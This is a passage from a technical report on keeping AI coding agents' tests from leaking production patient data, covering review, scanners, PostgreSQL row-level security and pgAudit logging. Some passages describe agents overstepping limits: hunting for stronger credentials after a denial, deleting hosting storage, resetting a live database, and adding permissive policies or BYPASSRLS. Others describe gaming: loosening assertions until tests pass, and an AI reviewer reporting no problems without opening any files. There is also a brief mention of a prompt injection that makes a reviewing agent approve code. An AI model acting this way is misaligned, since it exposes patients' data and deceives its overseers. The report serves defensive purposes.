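However, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. The count of human reviews includes brief approvals like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and it would miss anyone who read a pull request closely without leaving a record.

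Some evidence also suggests that people review AI-generated code more carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more review rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a study of comments on agents' pull requests in which reviewers frequently raised testing and security.

Milanese and colleagues found that pull requests made with agents add tests more often, and modify them less often, than other pull requests do. This makes agents' work harder to review. Developers interviewed in 2018 found new code harder to review than edited code, because with an edit they could ask why a particular line had changed. Reviewers can't do that with a new isolation check, which has no earlier version to compare it with.

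### What developers say about reviewing agents' code

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. More respondents gave agents a high degree of autonomy in testing (53%) than in any other activity.

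Even a careful code review doesn't cover what an agent did while writing the code. An agent with permission to query live appointments could do so and still submit a good test with invented patients, and the pull request wouldn't show the query.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about such permissions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The types of action included access to personal or customer data and changes to CI or database configuration. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) approved both of these without a close look less often. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, which means many teams would have no record to check later.

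These answers describe what developers believe they do. The sample also isn't representative, since the researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, filled in too quickly or otherwise unsuitable.

### An experiment on leaking tests

None of these studies measured whether reviewers catch data leaks in tests. A comment on a test file shows that somebody looked at it, but not that they found out which database the test connects to. The bugs planted in the 2019 study are also an imperfect guide to data leaks, because a test can leak data while running exactly as its author intended.

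An experiment could measure this with fictional patients and a mock "live" database. Each developer would review several ordinary pull requests for a booking system, including one with an isolation check that leaks data. Another would contain a harmless test with some of the same signs, such as an owner role during set-up and a report with only a row count. Without the harmless test, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

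The researchers would randomly assign developers to receive no special instruction, the one-sentence instruction, or the full checklist. They would also vary whether the evidence of the leak was in the test file or only in a shared fixture or configuration file. Raters who didn't know which group each developer was in would judge whether each comment identified the leak. The developers should believe they are doing a general review, because a warning about leaks would itself be an instruction.

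If the instruction raised detection from 17% to 40%, the same difference that reading order made in 2019, a study with about 60 developers per group would have an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more people to find a smaller effect, or to report separate results for leaks in the test and leaks in the configuration.

Eye tracking could help explain why reviewers miss the leak. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it while developers reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Using the same kind of label in the leak experiment would show whether reviewers treat a test differently when they believe an agent wrote it, and eye tracking would show whether those who missed the leak had ever looked at the relevant line.

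The remedy would depend on how reviewers missed the leak. If they overlooked it mainly when the evidence was in the configuration, review tools could display the database address next to the test. If they read the line that writes patients' names to a file and still approved it, they would need to learn that an isolation check does not need those names.

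## What do code scanners and AI reviewers miss in test code?

Human reviewers often skip test files, so a team may rely on automatic tools to catch tests that leak user data. Code scanners apply fixed rules, while AI reviewers use a language model to read and comment on changes. Both can find some leaks, but common settings exclude test files, and the code alone often doesn't show which database a test will reach.

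### Following an appointment from the query to the file

Static analysis examines code without running it. One method, taint tracking, marks data where it enters the program (the source) and follows it through variables and functions to see whether it reaches an operation where it could do harm (the sink). In the leaking clinic test, the source is the query that selects every appointment. The test stores the rows in a variable, a loop turns each row into a line of text, and the sink is the command that writes those lines to the report file. GitHub's *Assessing code scanning alerts for your repository* describes a view that lists the steps of such a path in order, so a reviewer can check each one.

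Scanners mostly use taint tracking to find untrusted input that reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command, rather than private data that leaks out. By default, CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, tracks data that arrives over the network. *Add threat-modeling section to C# MaD docs*, an addition to CodeQL's documentation, puts database reads in a separate group of "local" sources, which a team has to switch on. According to GitHub, that option is still in preview and covers only Java, Kotlin and C#, so it wouldn't help a team that uses Rails. It also treats database contents as possibly malicious rather than private.

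GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* says that this kind of analysis can find leaks of sensitive information too. But the scanner has to recognise which information is sensitive, and a column called "reason" doesn't look like health data, so a team that wants to catch the clinic test will probably have to write its own rule.

Even a good scanner rule can't detect whether the appointments are real. The test reads the database address from an environment variable when it starts, so the path from query to file is the same for six invented appointments as for 40,000 real ones.

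The reviewer may also never see the alert, because GitHub shows an alert on a pull request only if the changed lines include every line the alert identifies. Suppose an older shared helper fetches the appointments and the new test writes them to a file. An alert that identifies both the line that fetches the data and the line that writes it won't appear on the pull request, though it can still appear in the repository's list of alerts after the merge.

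### Why scanners leave tests out

Semgrep, a scanner that teams can extend with their own rules, by default skips folders named `test`, `tests` or `testsuite` and files whose names end in `_test.go`. Rails normally keeps its tests in a folder named `test`, so Semgrep wouldn't scan the clinic test. Some Rails teams use a different testing tool and keep their tests in a folder named `spec`, which Semgrep doesn't skip by default. Two similar projects can therefore get different coverage without anyone choosing it. Semgrep's experimental `--x-ls` option lists the files that a scan would include.

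GitHub's code scanning reports problems in tests, but it labels those alerts "Test" based on the file's path, and users can't change a file's category. An optional filter, "Only alerts in application code", hides these alerts. A GitHub engineer explains in the forum thread *Application Code?* that the filter also hides alerts in documentation, third-party code and generated code. A security team that always uses this filter would never see an alert about the clinic test. In 2023, GitHub added a search by file path (*Code scanning can filter alerts by language and file path*), which can list only the alerts in the test folder.

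These defaults sensibly limit false alarms. Tests are full of things that look dangerous, such as made-up passwords and deliberately malicious input, and developers who see too many harmless alerts stop reading them. In interviews reported in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent said false alarms were common and costly. The best techniques in that study used language models to remove 94% to 98% of them. This is encouraging for teams that want to scan more code, although the study wasn't about tests.

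To make Semgrep scan test folders, a team has to put its own ignore file, .semgrepignore, at the top of the project and leave the test folders out of it. That file replaces the default list, so the team must copy over any entries it still wants, such as folders of third-party code. Teams that use Semgrep's online platform may have to change a second list there. Semgrep warns that developers can edit the new file and recommends keeping it in Git so that every change is recorded. A pull request that puts the test folders back on the list deserves as much attention as one that changes a database connection.

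### A narrow rule for test folders

Running every security rule on every test would bring back the harmless alerts. A separate scan of the test folders could instead use one rule that flags a production server's host name, a connection under a privileged role such as the owner role, and any query result that reaches a file or a network call.

The conditions don't deserve equal weight. Hardly any test needs the name of a production server, so an alert for one could block the merge until somebody explains it. A privileged role is common in set-up code and merits only a note to the reviewer. Only the third condition catches the leaking clinic test, whose file contains no server name. The scan should also cover the database configuration and CI workflow files, where a server name or role is more likely to appear than in a test.

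The rule would raise a false alarm on a test of the booking system's export button. That test creates three fictional appointments, exports them to a spreadsheet and checks that the spreadsheet contains three rows. The rule would flag it because query results reach a file, but the developer intended that. Semgrep lets a developer mark such a line with a comment, and the platform still keeps a record of the finding, marked as ignored. A short reason in the comment would help the next reviewer judge whether the exception still makes sense.

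The rule would miss a test that connects to the live database through DATABASE_URL and uses pgTAP's is_empty() to check that clinic A can't see clinic B's appointments. The test contains no server name and no line that writes a file, but when it fails, it prints real appointments to the CI log. The database label check described earlier would stop this test because that check runs once the database address is known.

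### Secrets and personal data in the change

Secret scanning searches a change for passwords, keys and tokens. Semgrep's version disregards both the default ignore file and the team's own, so it scans test folders unless someone excludes them separately. It could catch a live connection string, including its password, that a developer pastes into a test. It would find nothing in the leaking clinic test, because that test gets its connection from the framework.

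Personal-data detection looks for values such as email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, often by their format. On a pull request, it is most useful for new snapshots and fixture files, because any real appointments in them would be part of the change. It can't check the clinic test's report file, because that file doesn't exist until the test runs.

A team can keep realistic invented data from setting off the detector by agreeing to use values that can't belong to anyone. The domain example.com is reserved for examples, and in North America the phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction. If every invented patient record uses these, the detector can ignore them and flag any other email address or phone number. Names and free text remain a problem, since "follow-up for my son Daniel" has no format to search for.

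### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can find faults without a rule for each one. It can open the configuration file, trace the connection to its source and flag an isolation check that saves patients' names. No published study measures how often AI reviewers do this for tests that leak data, but two recent studies measured how well they find security faults in pull requests generally.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on 40 Airbnb pull requests that had each introduced a confirmed vulnerability. The reviewer could read the rest of the code but wasn't told whether a pull request contained a vulnerability. It found 21 of the 40 vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5, 13 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 7 with Claude Opus 4.7. Only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 was statistically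 reliable.

Opus 4.7 scored low because in 12 of the 40 cases it reported no problems without opening any files. Most of these were small changes, such as a new dependency, a one-line parameter edit or a configuration change, but a one-line edit can point 200 tests at the live database. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri asked for an audit of existing code instead of a review of a change, all three models explored about twice as much and found more.

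An AI reviewer's instructions also affect what it misses. Airbnb's prompt for pull requests lists types of findings to leave out and favors missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. A team that uses an AI reviewer should check whether its instructions exclude test files, as Semgrep does by default. Looser instructions can lead to more false alarms. In SpecterOps' *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code* (2026), a security consultant reports that most of the vulnerabilities Claude Code raises on its own are false positives, and prefers to use it to understand how an application works. The Airbnb study doesn't show how common false alarms are, because it measured only how many known vulnerabilities the models found.

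A reviewer can also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. It blocked 24 of them but identified the vulnerability in only 16. Of the 14 pull requests where the fault was a missing check, it blocked nine and identified the fault in three. One of the 31 pull requests let users of one project reach another project's data. A reviewer blocked it over an unrelated problem with how the application displayed secrets, and fixing that problem would have left the data exposed.

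The same could happen with the clinic test. If an AI reviewer points out only that the assertion can never fail, the developer may fix the assertion and merge a test that still writes 40,000 appointments to a file.

CodeRabbit identified none of the seven vulnerabilities whose evidence lay outside the files that the pull request changed, but it identified 16 of the other 24. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of the 31 cases and identified none. PRGuard, Chen and colleagues' tool, identified 22 of the 31 when it ran on a DeepSeek model. The comparison with PRGuard is less certain because an earlier run of the tool on another model had discovered 12 of the cases.

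Both studies concern vulnerabilities in applications, and newer models may do better. But the database address for a test is usually in a file that the pull request doesn't change, and CodeRabbit found nothing in such files.

Some AI reviews run before a pull request exists. Anthropic offers a plugin that reviews Claude's changes when Claude commits or pushes them, and reads related files before it reports a problem. The plugin doesn't run this review on commits that a developer makes from their own terminal.

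### Can agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents can now do everything human review is meant to do, and at lower cost. He considers human review of agents' code a dead end, since agents produce more code than people can read and reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and let other agents approve the rest.

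*AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) says people should approve changes, especially those that affect security, architecture or production. It says AI-generated tests also need review, because the existence of a test doesn't show that the code is correct.

Neither paper tests its proposal. The Airbnb results count against Monperrus's claim that agents already find defects well enough, but they don't show that people would do better. All 40 pull requests had been merged, so any review at the time had missed the vulnerability. The sample excludes faults that human reviewers caught before merging.

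Both positions keep people in charge of risky changes, but in practice they differ on which changes count as risky. Monperrus lists test additions among the routine changes that agents already review with little human oversight, and the leaking clinic test would be submitted as one. A team could follow most of his proposal and still catch that test by judging risk from what the code can access. Any pull request that changes a database connection, passes a new secret to the tests or triggers the narrow rule would then need a person's approval, whatever its title.

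Monperrus also concedes that a model may overlook the same kinds of fault that it tends to write, and he suggests using reviewers built on different models. He also notes that a comment in the code can contain a prompt injection meant to make the reviewing agent approve the change. He says agents already flag code that logs personal data, but he doesn't trust them to judge whether a change violates users' reasonable expectations of privacy. Flagging such logging would help with the clinic test, but catching a test that sends real data to a service the team uses every day might require that judgment about privacy.

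### When one model writes both the code and the test

A model that writes a feature and then its test can make the same mistake in both. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions to programming exercises from five models and asked the same models for tests. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when they were requested in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when the models were given only the task description in a new conversation. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't close the gap. Both rates are low partly because the researchers kept the faults that were hardest to find.

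*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a test requiring the answer "false" when it saw faulty code, and one requiring "true" when it saw the correct code. The faulty code would pass the first test.

Suppose an agent writes a row-level rule that limits each clinic to its own appointments, with an exception for appointments that have no clinic, and then writes a test from that rule. The test data includes three of clinic A's appointments and one with no clinic. The rule shows clinic A four appointments, so the agent asserts that the count is four, and the test passes even though every clinic can see the appointment with no clinic. If the agent also wrongly assumed while writing the rule that DATABASE_URL pointed to a test system, it will probably assume the same when it writes the test.

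Starting a new conversation with only the requirement, that a clinic sees its own appointments and no others, keeps the faulty code out of the model's context. It doesn't remove the model's general habits, and a person still has to check what the test asserts, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concludes. This is quick for an isolation check, because anyone who knows that clinic A has three appointments can see that the expected count shouldn't be four.

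## How far can database permissions prevent or reveal the reading?

Reviewers and scanners often have to judge a test without knowing which database it will reach, but permissions apply when the test runs its query. If the leaking clinic test's database role may not read appointments, the test gets an error instead of 40,000 records, regardless of its name or who approved it. PostgreSQL can restrict reading by database, table, column and row.

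### Who may connect

A role has to log in before it can query anything. The server's pg_hba.conf file controls which roles may connect to which databases and from which network addresses. The role also needs the CONNECT permission on the database. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, the server checks both when a connection starts.

The CONNECT privilege is easy to overlook because PostgreSQL grants it on each new database to PUBLIC, which means all roles. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the version 17 manual, shows that this is still the default. All databases on a server also share the same roles. If the booking company keeps its test and live databases on one server, a role created for CI can log in to the live database unless pg_hba.conf forbids it.

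Two commands close this gap:

```sql
REVOKE CONNECT ON DATABASE bookings FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE bookings TO clinic_app;
```

A test that uses the CI role and the wrong database name now fails at login. This helps teams whose connection strings for testing and production differ only in the database name, as long as the tests have their own role.

### Grants on tables and columns

In PostgreSQL, a new table can be accessed only by its owner and by superusers, which are roles that skip almost all permission checks. Other roles must be granted the SELECT permission to read it. There is no separate permission for exporting, so a role that can read the appointments table can also export it in bulk with the COPY TO command.

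A role can also get SELECT indirectly, through PUBLIC or a group role it belongs to, so it may still have access after its own grant is revoked. The function has_table_privilege, described in PostgreSQL's *System Information Functions and Operators*, returns true or false depending on whether a role actually has access. An administrator can use it to confirm that the CI role can't read the live appointments table, without reading any appointments.

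Grants can also cover single columns:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (id, clinic_id) ON appointments TO isolation_check;
```

This role can count each clinic's appointments but can't read a patient's name or reason for visiting. If a query includes even one forbidden column, the whole query fails. In the PostgreSQL manual's example, a role named alice gets "permission denied" when it requests a whole table of user accounts, including password hashes, but gets all three rows when it requests only the columns it may read. The leaking clinic test selects every column, so it would fail under this role. A check that only counts rows by clinic would still work.

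In PostgreSQL, if a role already has SELECT on the whole table, revoking it for one column has no effect. Berkus (2012), in *Add remark about column privileges to clarify*, proposed a warning about this for the manual after a quick poll showed that even people with years of PostgreSQL experience were unsure how it worked, and the maintainers added it. Adela (2025), in *Postgres Row-Level Security Footguns*, a post for the database tool company Bytebase, still suggests revoking two columns to hide Social Security numbers and salaries, which fails without any warning if the role can read the whole table. The safe way is to revoke the table grant and then grant the permitted columns by name.

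### The rule for the clinics' rows

In PostgreSQL, a row-level rule is a policy, and this one keeps the clinics apart:

```sql
ALTER TABLE appointments ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_clinic ON appointments
  USING (clinic_id = current_setting('app.clinic_id')::int)
  WITH CHECK (clinic_id = current_setting('app.clinic_id')::int);
```

The application puts the current clinic's number in the setting `app.clinic_id` at the start of each transaction. The USING condition decides which existing appointments a query can reach. WITH CHECK applies to new and changed appointments, so staff at clinic A can't create one for clinic B. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, the database uses the USING condition for both purposes if the policy has no WITH CHECK, so the last line only makes the rule easier to read. (Adela warns that omitting it lets users insert rows they can't see, which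 contradicts the manual.)

A role still needs SELECT on the table before the policy can filter any rows. If nobody has ever set `app.clinic_id` on the connection, the query fails with an error instead of returning every clinic's rows.

By default, PostgreSQL combines a table's policies with OR, so each new one can only widen access. Suppose a coding agent can't see the rows its test needs and adds a second policy whose condition is `true`. If the policy names no role, it applies to every role, and every clinic can then see every appointment. A developer can instead declare a policy RESTRICTIVE, so that rows must satisfy it as well as the others.

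PostgreSQL's *pg_policies* describes a built-in view that lists each policy on the live system with its table, roles and condition. A reviewer can compare that list with the policies in the repository to check whether the live system has a particular policy at all. Otherwise, somebody might be tempted to run a test on production to find out.

### Who escapes the policy

PostgreSQL's *rls.c*, the source file with the code that decides whether policies apply to a query, checks the exceptions in this order:

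1. If row-level security is off for the table, no policy applies.
2. If the role is a superuser or has an attribute called BYPASSRLS, no policy applies.
3. If the role owns the table, no policy applies, unless the table has the option FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY.
4. In all other cases, the policies apply.

FORCE never applies to a superuser, because the code exempts superusers before it checks that option. For an ordinary owner role, FORCE protects against accidents, since a test that connects as the owner by mistake gets one clinic's appointments or an error. It doesn't stop a program written to read everything, because the owner can remove the option with one command.

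A restricted role can also read rows the policy should hide by using a view, a stored query that works like a table. PostgreSQL normally checks access to the underlying table using the permissions of the view's owner. If the owner role created a view of today's appointments, any role with SELECT on the view can see today's patients at all 25 clinics. Since version 15, developers can set the view's security_invoker option to make PostgreSQL use the caller's permissions instead.

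A materialized view is riskier still, because it stores its results in a separate copy that the policy on the appointments table doesn't protect. A team that limits what the CI role may read therefore has to check the role's grants on views as well as tables.

### One count, three roles

A single query shows how much the role matters. Suppose an administrator makes a protected copy of the production database and adds the two fictional clinics, A and B, with three appointments each. Three roles then run the same count while acting as clinic A, whose number is 901:

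```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.clinic_id', '901', true);
SELECT count(*) FROM appointments;
ROLLBACK;
```

The administrator then switches off row-level security for the table and repeats all three counts.

| Role | Count with the policy on | Count with row-level security off |
|---|---|---|
| Owner role | 40,006 | 40,006 |
| Restricted role | 3 | 40,006 |
| Test role with no grant | Permission denied | Permission denied |

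Only the restricted role can test the policy, because only its query result depends on whether the policy works. The owner's query returns 40,006 either way, and it runs over every patient's appointments. Neon demonstrates the same difference between two roles on a table of projects.

An isolation check run under the owner role can pass or fail for the wrong reason. If it counts only the appointments whose clinic is A, it finds three and passes because the query's own condition filtered the rows. If it also counts B's appointments and expects zero, it finds three and fails, although the policy is working. A developer or agent who doesn't know that the owner is exempt from the policy may then loosen the assertion until the test passes, which could be how some tests end up asserting that a count is zero or more.

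The *Row Level Security* guide for MikroORM, a library that connects TypeScript programs to databases, recommends testing policies on PGlite, a version of PostgreSQL that runs in memory without a server. PGlite suits isolation checks because it starts empty and has no network address to misconfigure. But it connects as a superuser, so a test has to create an ordinary role and switch to it before the policies take effect.

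According to the guide, MikroORM rejects these policies on SQLite, a simpler database that many teams use to speed up tests, because SQLite has no row-level security. If the library ignored the policies instead, tests would pass even though nothing enforced the policies.

### Errors that reveal a misdirected test

When a row-level security policy hides rows, the query returns fewer of them without raising an error. A missing grant is easier to notice because it raises an error that includes the table's name. The CI role has no reason to access the live appointments, so even one permission error there is worth investigating. The most likely cause is a wrong database address. Permission errors on a test database are much less concerning, since a developer may have forgotten to add a grant for a new table.

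Denying a coding agent access can also prompt it to look for a stronger credential, as happened at PocketOS. The denial therefore protects the records only if the agent can't find another credential that works.

A test can ask about its own role before it reads anything:

```sql
SELECT session_user, current_user,
       row_security_active('appointments');
```

PostgreSQL's row_security_active function uses the same code that decides whether policies apply to a query. It returns false for a superuser, for a role with BYPASSRLS, for the table's owner unless FORCE is set, and for everyone if row-level security is off. An isolation check should stop unless the function returns true. Neon suggests a simpler guard that fails the build if the connection string contains the user name "postgres" or "neondb_owner". This guard needs no database connection, but it would miss a privileged role with any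 other name.

Both current_user and session_user matter because a test may log in as the owner and then switch to the restricted role. After the switch, current_user is the restricted role and row_security_active returns true, but session_user is still the owner, so any later line of the test can switch back. The test is safer if it logs in as the restricted role, so that both names match.

A true result doesn't show that the policy is correct, because the function returns true even for a policy whose condition is `true`. It also doesn't show which database the test has reached, because the function returns true for the restricted role on the live system too. The test still needs the database label check described earlier.

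Turning off the `row_security` setting provides a stricter check, because PostgreSQL then raises an error instead of applying a policy. The restricted role's count fails with an error saying the query `would be affected by row-level security policy for table "appointments"`. The owner's count still returns 40,006, because no policy applies to it. A test can run the count with the setting off and require the error. If the query succeeds instead, the test prints only the row count.

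The name of the `row_security` setting is misleading. Adela recommends it as a way to disable row-level security temporarily while debugging, but it has never worked that way for a restricted role in a finished release. Lane (2016), in *Adjust behavior of row_security GUC to match the docs*, explains that the developers had agreed that turning it off should only produce an error. The code still let table owners bypass the policies, and the developers treated this as a bug to fix before releasing version 9.5.0.

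Turning `row_security` off can also reveal that a view bypasses a table's row policies. Suppose the restricted role counts the rows in the owner's view of today's appointments. `row_security_active` returns true for the appointments table, because the policy would apply if the role queried the table directly. But with `row_security` off, the count through the view raises no error, which shows that no policy is filtering it.

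PostgreSQL's backup tool, pg_dump, turns `row_security` off by default, according to PostgreSQL's *Client Connection Defaults*. A backup under a restricted role then fails instead of silently leaving out most of the appointments. A role that makes complete backups must therefore bypass the row-level security policies, so its password is as sensitive as the owner's.

### A separate role for each job

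The booking company can use these rules to give each program only the access it needs:

| Role | Who uses it | On the live server | On the test server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | The deployment job | Owns the tables | Owns the tables |
| Application | The booking system and, on the test server, isolation checks | Reads and writes appointments under the policy | Same grants and policy, different password |
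| CI | The job that prepares test databases | Doesn't exist | Creates an empty database for each run |
| Coding agent | The agent | Doesn't exist | Uses a development database with invented rows |

Giving the agent, the tests and the application separate roles also makes a refused query easier to interpret. If they share a role, the team can't tell from the database's records which of them ran a query, and can't block one without blocking the others.

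The isolation check doesn't need the owner role. The migration role creates the tables before the test starts, and the check can then insert three appointments as clinic A and three as clinic B, because WITH CHECK allows each clinic to add its own.

Migrations still need careful review, because they run as the owner on the live system. One line can grant SELECT to another role, disable row-level security or create a view that shows all clinics. Some of these lines come from tools such as MikroORM. According to its guide, the schema generator may propose dropping handwritten policies and disabling row-level security after an upgrade, because the policies aren't declared in the application's code. A developer who approves the generated migration without reading it would remove the separation between the clinics' data.

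New tables can open a similar gap. MikroORM's guide suggests saving work by automatically giving the application role access to all future tables. If a developer then adds a table of prescriptions and forgets to set up row-level security for it, the role can read every clinic's prescriptions. Neon offers a short CI query that lists tables without row-level security and fails the build if it finds any. The query reads only table metadata, so it exposes no patient data.

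Roles alone don't protect the live records from a test that can log in with another account's password. The test environment should therefore contain no production credentials, whether in its files, its environment variables or the secrets that CI passes to the test job. The deployment job can have the migration password, but only if the tests run in a separate job that can't read it.

The network can provide a second barrier. The live server should accept connections only from the application's machines and the one that runs deployments. A list of allowed addresses works better than a list of blocked ones, because hosted CI machines often change their addresses between runs. With this rule, a CI job can't connect to the live server even if it uses the owner's password from an old script.

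Neither barrier applies to a key for the hosting account. In Neon's example workflow, the CI job uses an API key to copy the production database, including its roles. The job then requests a connection string by naming a role. It names the restricted role, but could probably use the same key to get the owner's string too. A team that wants to keep production credentials out of CI must treat such a key as a production credential, unless the parent database is masked or synthetic.

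Short-lived credentials help with passwords that people copy and forget. If a connection string expires after an hour, a copy left in an export script in March can't open the database in April. But expiry does little to limit a single run. At about 200 characters each, 40,000 appointments come to roughly 8 megabytes, which a test can copy in seconds.

### Why read-only access isn't enough for agents

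Developers who have read about agents deleting databases often give their own agents read-only access, which prevents some of that damage. For example, when Claude Opus 5 entered a live database's address as Prisma's shadow database, a role without permission to change the tables would have stopped the reset. Read-only access wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the storage through the hosting company rather than a database role.

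Read-only access does not prevent exfiltration. The leaking clinic test only reads appointments from the database, and it writes its report to the machine where it runs. Once the database has returned the rows, its permissions can't prevent the test from creating that file or keep the rows out of an agent's conversation.

"Read-only" access can mean two things. A role may have only SELECT permission on the tables, or the setting `default_transaction_read_only` may make new transactions read-only by default. A program can override this default, so if its role also has permission to delete appointments, the setting prevents only accidental writes.

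A read-only role can increase the exposure. Suppose an administrator creates one for an agent, and the agent's first query fails because it hasn't set a clinic. The quickest fix is to give the role BYPASSRLS, which exempts it from row-level security. The role can then read every appointment at every clinic, though it still can't change anything.

An agent writing a test usually needs the structure of the data, such as column names and types. It can get this from the migration files or an empty test database. On PostgreSQL, a role that can connect but has no grants on any table can also look up names in the system catalogs, the tables that describe the database's structure.

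### What permissions can't stop

The booking system has to show patients' names to clinic staff, so its database role must be able to read them. PostgreSQL can't distinguish a receptionist's screen from a test that uses the same role and saves the rows. Such a test can also read each clinic's rows in turn. Neon describes a stronger setup, where the policy takes the user's identity from a signed login token that the database verifies. A test would then need a valid token from each clinic, though it could still copy everything that one token allows it to read.

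Hidden rows can also affect what a query does. PostgreSQL's uniqueness checks ignore the policies because they have to compare new rows with all existing ones. Suppose the patients table has a policy like the one for appointments and allows each email address only once across all clinics. A receptionist at clinic A tries to register a new patient, and the database rejects the email address as a duplicate. If clinic A has no patient with that address, the receptionist has learned that the person attends another clinic on the system. If the system serves only fertility clinics, the receptionist has also learned medical information about the person.

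Adela's fix is to require the address to be unique only within each clinic. An isolation check can test this by registering the same invented address at A and at B and asserting that both succeed. Links between tables can reveal rows in a similar way, because the database accepts a new record that refers to a hidden one only if the hidden one exists.

Adela also describes attacks that infer hidden rows from how long a query takes, and a flaw in older versions of PostgreSQL that exposed sampled values through the statistics used to plan queries. The developers fixed the flaw in May 2019. Exploiting either one takes deliberate effort, so they matter more for an attacker with a database login than for a careless test.

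A more ordinary risk, described earlier, is that a pooled connection carries one clinic's setting over to another clinic's request. A plain SET command can cause this because its value outlasts the transaction. The count above avoids this by passing `true` to set_config, which limits the value to one transaction. Adela's example has a comment that the application sets the tenant for each transaction, but the code below it uses plain SET, so a developer who copies it into a pooled application could introduce this leak.

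According to MikroORM's guide, a setting whose value is limited to one transaction contains an empty string afterwards, whereas a fresh connection would not have the setting at all. The clinics' policy converts the setting to a number, which fails on an empty string, so a request that doesn't set its clinic gets an error. If the clinic identifiers were text, there would be no conversion to fail, and the request could return any appointments whose clinic identifier was an empty string. An isolation check can cover this case by running one transaction as clinic A and then counting rows on the same connection with no clinic set. The count should fail or return zero.

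## How can a leak be noticed and contained after the test has run?

If the leaking clinic test had a database role that could read the appointments, it has already run and passed. The team can still detect the leak through the database's log, a planted record that turns up where it shouldn't, or a connection from CI to an unfamiliar address.

### What PostgreSQL logs by default

PostgreSQL normally keeps no record of a successful read. According to PostgreSQL's *Error Reporting and Logging*, the `log_statement` setting controls which statements the server logs, and its default is "none". The values "ddl" and "mod" cover changes to tables and data. Only "all" includes SELECT, the command that the leaking test uses.

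Failed queries are an exception, because the server logs the text of any statement that causes an error. The permission errors that reveal a misdirected test therefore reach the log even if nobody has configured it. But by default each line begins with only a time and a process number. The `log_line_prefix` setting can add the role, database and client address. It's worth adding these early because the setting only affects new entries.

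Logging connections is an easy first step, though it is off by default. When it is on, the server records the role and database each time a program logs in. Even one login to the live server from a CI job justifies an investigation.

With `log_statement` set to "all", the server logs every query but not the number of rows it returned. It also logs the values that an application passes with a query, so detailed logging can itself leak data. For example, a new booking would put the patient's name in the log.

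### What pgAudit adds

pgAudit, an open-source extension for PostgreSQL, writes more detailed entries to the same log. It can log whole classes of statement, such as all reads, or only statements that touch chosen tables or columns. One of its settings, `pgaudit.log_rows`, adds the number of rows that a statement retrieved or changed. That setting is off by default, and so is the one that names each table. Installing pgAudit without configuring it records nothing.

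The booking company could use these settings on both its test server and its live server:

```
log_line_prefix = '%t %u@%d %h '
pgaudit.log = 'read'
pgaudit.log_relation = on
pgaudit.log_rows = on
```

When the honest test acts as clinic A and counts B's appointments, the test server would log something like this:

```
2026-10-05 14:02:11 UTC clinic_app@bookings_test 10.0.8.21 LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,12,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.appointments,SELECT count(*) FROM appointments WHERE clinic_id = 902,<not logged>,1
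```

The leaking test would produce this entry on the live server:

```
2026-10-05 14:02:13 UTC clinic_owner@bookings 10.0.8.21 LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.appointments,SELECT * FROM appointments,<not logged>,40000
```

The number at the end is how many rows the query returned. For the honest test it is 1, because a query that counts appointments returns one row whatever the total. The log therefore can't show whether the test found any of B's appointments, but it does show that no list of appointments left the database.

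| Field | Honest test | Leaking test | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role and database | `clinic_app` on `bookings_test` | `clinic_owner` on `bookings` | Shows privileged access to live data |
| Table | `appointments` | `appointments` | Finds the entries, but doesn't separate the tests |
| Rows returned | 1 | 40,000 | Shows how much the test read |
| Time | During the CI run | During the CI run | Links the entry to a run and a commit |
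| Client address | CI machine | CI machine | Suspicious only in the live server's log |

An alert on row counts needs a threshold based on normal use. A receptionist's screen might show 50 appointments, while the nightly backup reads all of them. The alert should add up the rows for each connection, because Rails often fetches a large table in batches of 1,000 and each batch gets its own log entry.

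Logging every read on a busy system can fill a disk and slow the database, according to pgAudit's documentation. The company can instead log reads only by particular roles. If it logs only the owner role, which rarely needs to read appointments, the log would stay short, but it would not record reads by a test that used the application's password.

pgAudit can't reliably audit superusers, who can change its settings. Hosting companies may restrict it too. AWS's *Auditing database objects* shows a similar log entry from Amazon's hosted PostgreSQL, but AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension* allows only one value for the role that selects which tables to audit. A team with a hosted database should check that it can turn on row counts.

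### When everyone uses the same password

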